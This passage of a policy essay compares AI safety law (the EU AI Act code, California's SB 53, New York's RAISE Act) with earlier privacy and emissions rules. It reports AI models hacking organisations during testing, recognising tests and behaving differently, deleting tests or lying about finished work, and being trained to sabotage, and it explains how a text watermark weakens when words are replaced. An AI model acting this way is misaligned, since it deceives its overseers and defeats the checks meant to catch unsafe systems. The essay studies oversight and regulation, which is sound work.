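Researchers can also think they have fixed a model when the improvement comes from a quirk of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a team made models misbehave by training them on a narrow set of bad examples, then seemed to correct them with a handful of good ones. Most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. Once the team evened out the lengths, it could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

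This also suggests that training data are hard to screen. A screen for harmful content would not check response length, yet length affected how the models behaved in this experiment. A law that exempted developers who had screened their data could therefore have the same weakness as HIPAA's Safe Harbor, under which a file can have every listed identifier removed and still identify the patient.

Developers do much of this testing on their own products. Anthropic first published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, on 7 April. Three days later, the company clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering this. Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on a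 later report, praises the company for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

### Techniques already written into AI law

Three of the five relations between a tool and a rule already exist in AI law.

| Rule | Technique | Relation | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Any that keeps risk acceptable | Compliance method | In force |
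| EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes | Adequate safeguards, such as refusal training | Exemption | Adopted in July |
| EU duty to mark AI-generated content | A machine-readable mark | Incorporation | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own safety framework | Incorporation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's own safety framework | Incorporation | Due to start in January 2027 |

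The table has no prohibition, since none of these laws forbids an alignment technique, and no substitution, although companies have proposed one.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but it doesn't name a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, but following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may develop or release a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and has to justify them.

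The code requires every signatory to assess, among other risks, loss of control, including through misalignment, and to state the principles the model should follow. Tests must reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. The code suggests several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Independent evaluators must also test the model, with a small exemption if the company can find none or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

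Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

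Their first use may come soon. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these incidents, since it exempts some research. If it doesn't, the duty doesn't cover the stage where these models did their damage.

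California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Each company decides what its framework promises, but faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates the framework.

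The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. The law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

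Both the EU and California use computing power to decide which models their rules cover, and both thresholds are likely to work less well over time. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations might soon cover hundreds of models. California's higher threshold may instead miss dangerous models, because as training becomes more efficient, they may need fewer than 10^26 calculations.

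### Refusal training and watermarks

The clearest exemption for an alignment technique is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system isn't designed for this but could easily be made to do it is exempt if the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". According to the regulation's introduction, refusal training is one such measure, and measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. A provider whose safeguards stop working therefore loses the exemption, which is an improvement on Safe Harbor's fixed list.

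Marking AI-generated content shows what happens when lawmakers write a technique into law, though it isn't an alignment technique. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems new to the market have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and older ones since 2 December.

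A model can mark text by favouring a secret half of its vocabulary, which changes with each preceding word. A person who doesn't know the secret will use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word text. If the model uses 130, a detector can identify the mark with near certainty, because fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would reach that count by chance. But if someone replaces half the words, the count falls to about 115, which about one unmarked text in 50 would reach. The law requires the mark to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a provider can comply even if a determined person can remove the mark.

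### A delay for want of standards

Lawmakers also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, education and border control, because technical standards and other support were not ready. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but on 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to move that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) said the new dates would help ensure that the standards and support were in place first.

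In these standards, European standards bodies translate legal duties, such as "adequate accuracy", into tests and procedures. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. It may comply without them, but it then has to work out for itself what the law requires and risks getting it wrong.

The lack of standards was a real reason for delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the rules could have applied to the most sensitive uses six months after the Commission found that the tools were ready. The Commission probably would not have offered this early start if it had only wanted delay.

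The regulation attributes the delay partly to the late creation of national authorities, not only to late standards. The Council's announcement, reposted as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists a more competitive Europe as the first benefit. The Commission could have written mandatory "common specifications" to fill the gap in standards, but MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that it had no such plan. The final law dropped the link to readiness, so the rules will start on the fixed dates with or without standards.

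The duties for general-purpose models also lacked finished standards, yet they took effect on time. Independent experts had drafted a code of practice for them in nine months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over those models. The code, though imperfect, seems to have been enough to keep these duties on schedule, while lawmakers waited for better tools before applying the delayed rule.

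### Safety frameworks offered in place of law

AI companies have also offered their own safety work as a reason to hold back legislation. In March 2025, in comments on the White House's plans for AI, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would include relief from state laws. That August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California's SB 53 adopted only a narrow version of the August proposal, letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents.

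Congress has considered blocking state AI laws, known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Supporters of pre-emption mainly argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies and that the United States has to compete with China. Few argued that alignment techniques had made state laws unnecessary. Pre-emption could still leave company frameworks as the main safeguard before anyone has shown that they work.

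Substitution seems a more plausible explanation for what the state laws left out. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies to follow frameworks like those several already had. New York likewise dropped its ban on unreasonable risk. But Newsom publicly objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so company frameworks may have offered a convenient alternative without causing the veto.

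Anthropic's policy shows how weak a voluntary framework can be. In 2023 the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own, arguing that a pause by one developer while others carried on could make the world less safe. The company had published a separate document to satisfy SB 53, so the law did not cover the pause commitment. Anthropic's argument is strong, but it supports a law that binds every developer rather than reliance on any one company's promise.

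No published experiment seems to have tested whether news of safety measures changes support for AI laws. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development, but the poll did not test whether telling people about companies' existing safety frameworks would change their answers. The environmental experiments suggest that the effect on the public would be small, but they do not show how legislators, who are more likely to have read the frameworks, would respond.

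### Predictions and how they could fail

The five explanations for why some rules weakened and others tightened lead to different predictions about alignment techniques.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A binding duty already exists | If no law backs a costly safety promise, the company will drop it once rivals gain by ignoring it | Several leading developers keep such promises for years without a law |
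| A regulator can measure the result | If there is still no agreed measure of alignment, the first EU fines will concern visible failures, such as a hack or a missing report | The Commission fines a company mainly for poor results on alignment tests |
| Who controls the tool | If developers alone test a model, their figures will look better than those outsiders later obtain | Outside evaluators with full access repeatedly get the same figures |
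| Someone powerful loses | If a technique would delay a release, lawmakers will dilute or postpone the duty to use it | A legal duty to withhold unsafe models survives company opposition and a change of government |
| The law names the tool | If a law prescribes one alignment test, it will still do so after models have learned to pass it | An agency replaces the test within two years of good evidence that it has stopped working |

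The first prediction is based on Anthropic's decision, so that decision can't also count as evidence for it. A fairer test is what happens to other companies' voluntary promises from now on.

The prediction about powerful opponents is probably the safest, since New York has already dropped its ban on unreasonable risk. However, AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix everyday misalignment, because they lose customers if their models delete tests or lie about finished work, whereas advertisers gained nothing when people refused tracking. AI companies will probably accept laws that require these fixes. They will probably resist laws on rare and severe failures, where the safeguard costs money now and the benefit may never become visible.

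The EU code is meant to avoid the problem in the last row. It calls for companies to use at least "state of the art" methods, a standard that should rise as research advances, although similar wording in the GDPR has not clearly had that effect. The lead drafters also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. If the Commission hasn't updated the chapter by mid-2028, the code will have started to resemble HIPAA's list.

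### Where the comparison may break down

Some people will object that privacy and lending are poor guides to systems that may soon outperform the people who regulate them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its rules for high-risk systems will start to apply more than six years later, while developers replace their models every few months. The pace may increase further if AI systems take over alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the AI systems' results could be convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the research. Developers would then deploy a misaligned system with unjustified confidence.

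AI alignment failures could also be more severe than privacy failures. HHS was able to tighten its rule after Sweeney found the governor's hospital record because the damage was small and there was time to learn from it. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no chance to write a better rule afterwards.

The record is still relevant despite these objections, which make it more worrying. Officials can sometimes act quickly, and the EU nearly opened formal investigations within about four months of the first news of the hacks. But officials can also remove protections quickly, and the Commerce Department needed only a signature to ban noise in census statistics. More severe potential harm strengthens the case for acting before it occurs, but a company that would lose money by waiting has no less reason to oppose the law.

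A model may behave differently when someone is testing it, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Meta's reviewer and California's privacy investigators could assume that the software they examined was running as it normally did. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise tests without anyone intending to teach it to.

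The EU responded to the Volkswagen scandal by measuring cars on the road, and researchers are trying similar methods with AI. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes test scenarios made more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them, and an audit that caught a model trained to openly sabotage the company. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, says tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text have a place in pre-release audits, provided that auditors check the readings independently. The EU code also gives outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the reasoning models write out before answering.

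These methods should catch a careless or openly hostile system. But if a model misbehaves only in a rare situation that no tester has thought of, a regulator has nothing to measure until that situation arises. A car with faulty emissions controls is easier to catch because it pollutes on every trip and a roadside sensor will eventually detect it.
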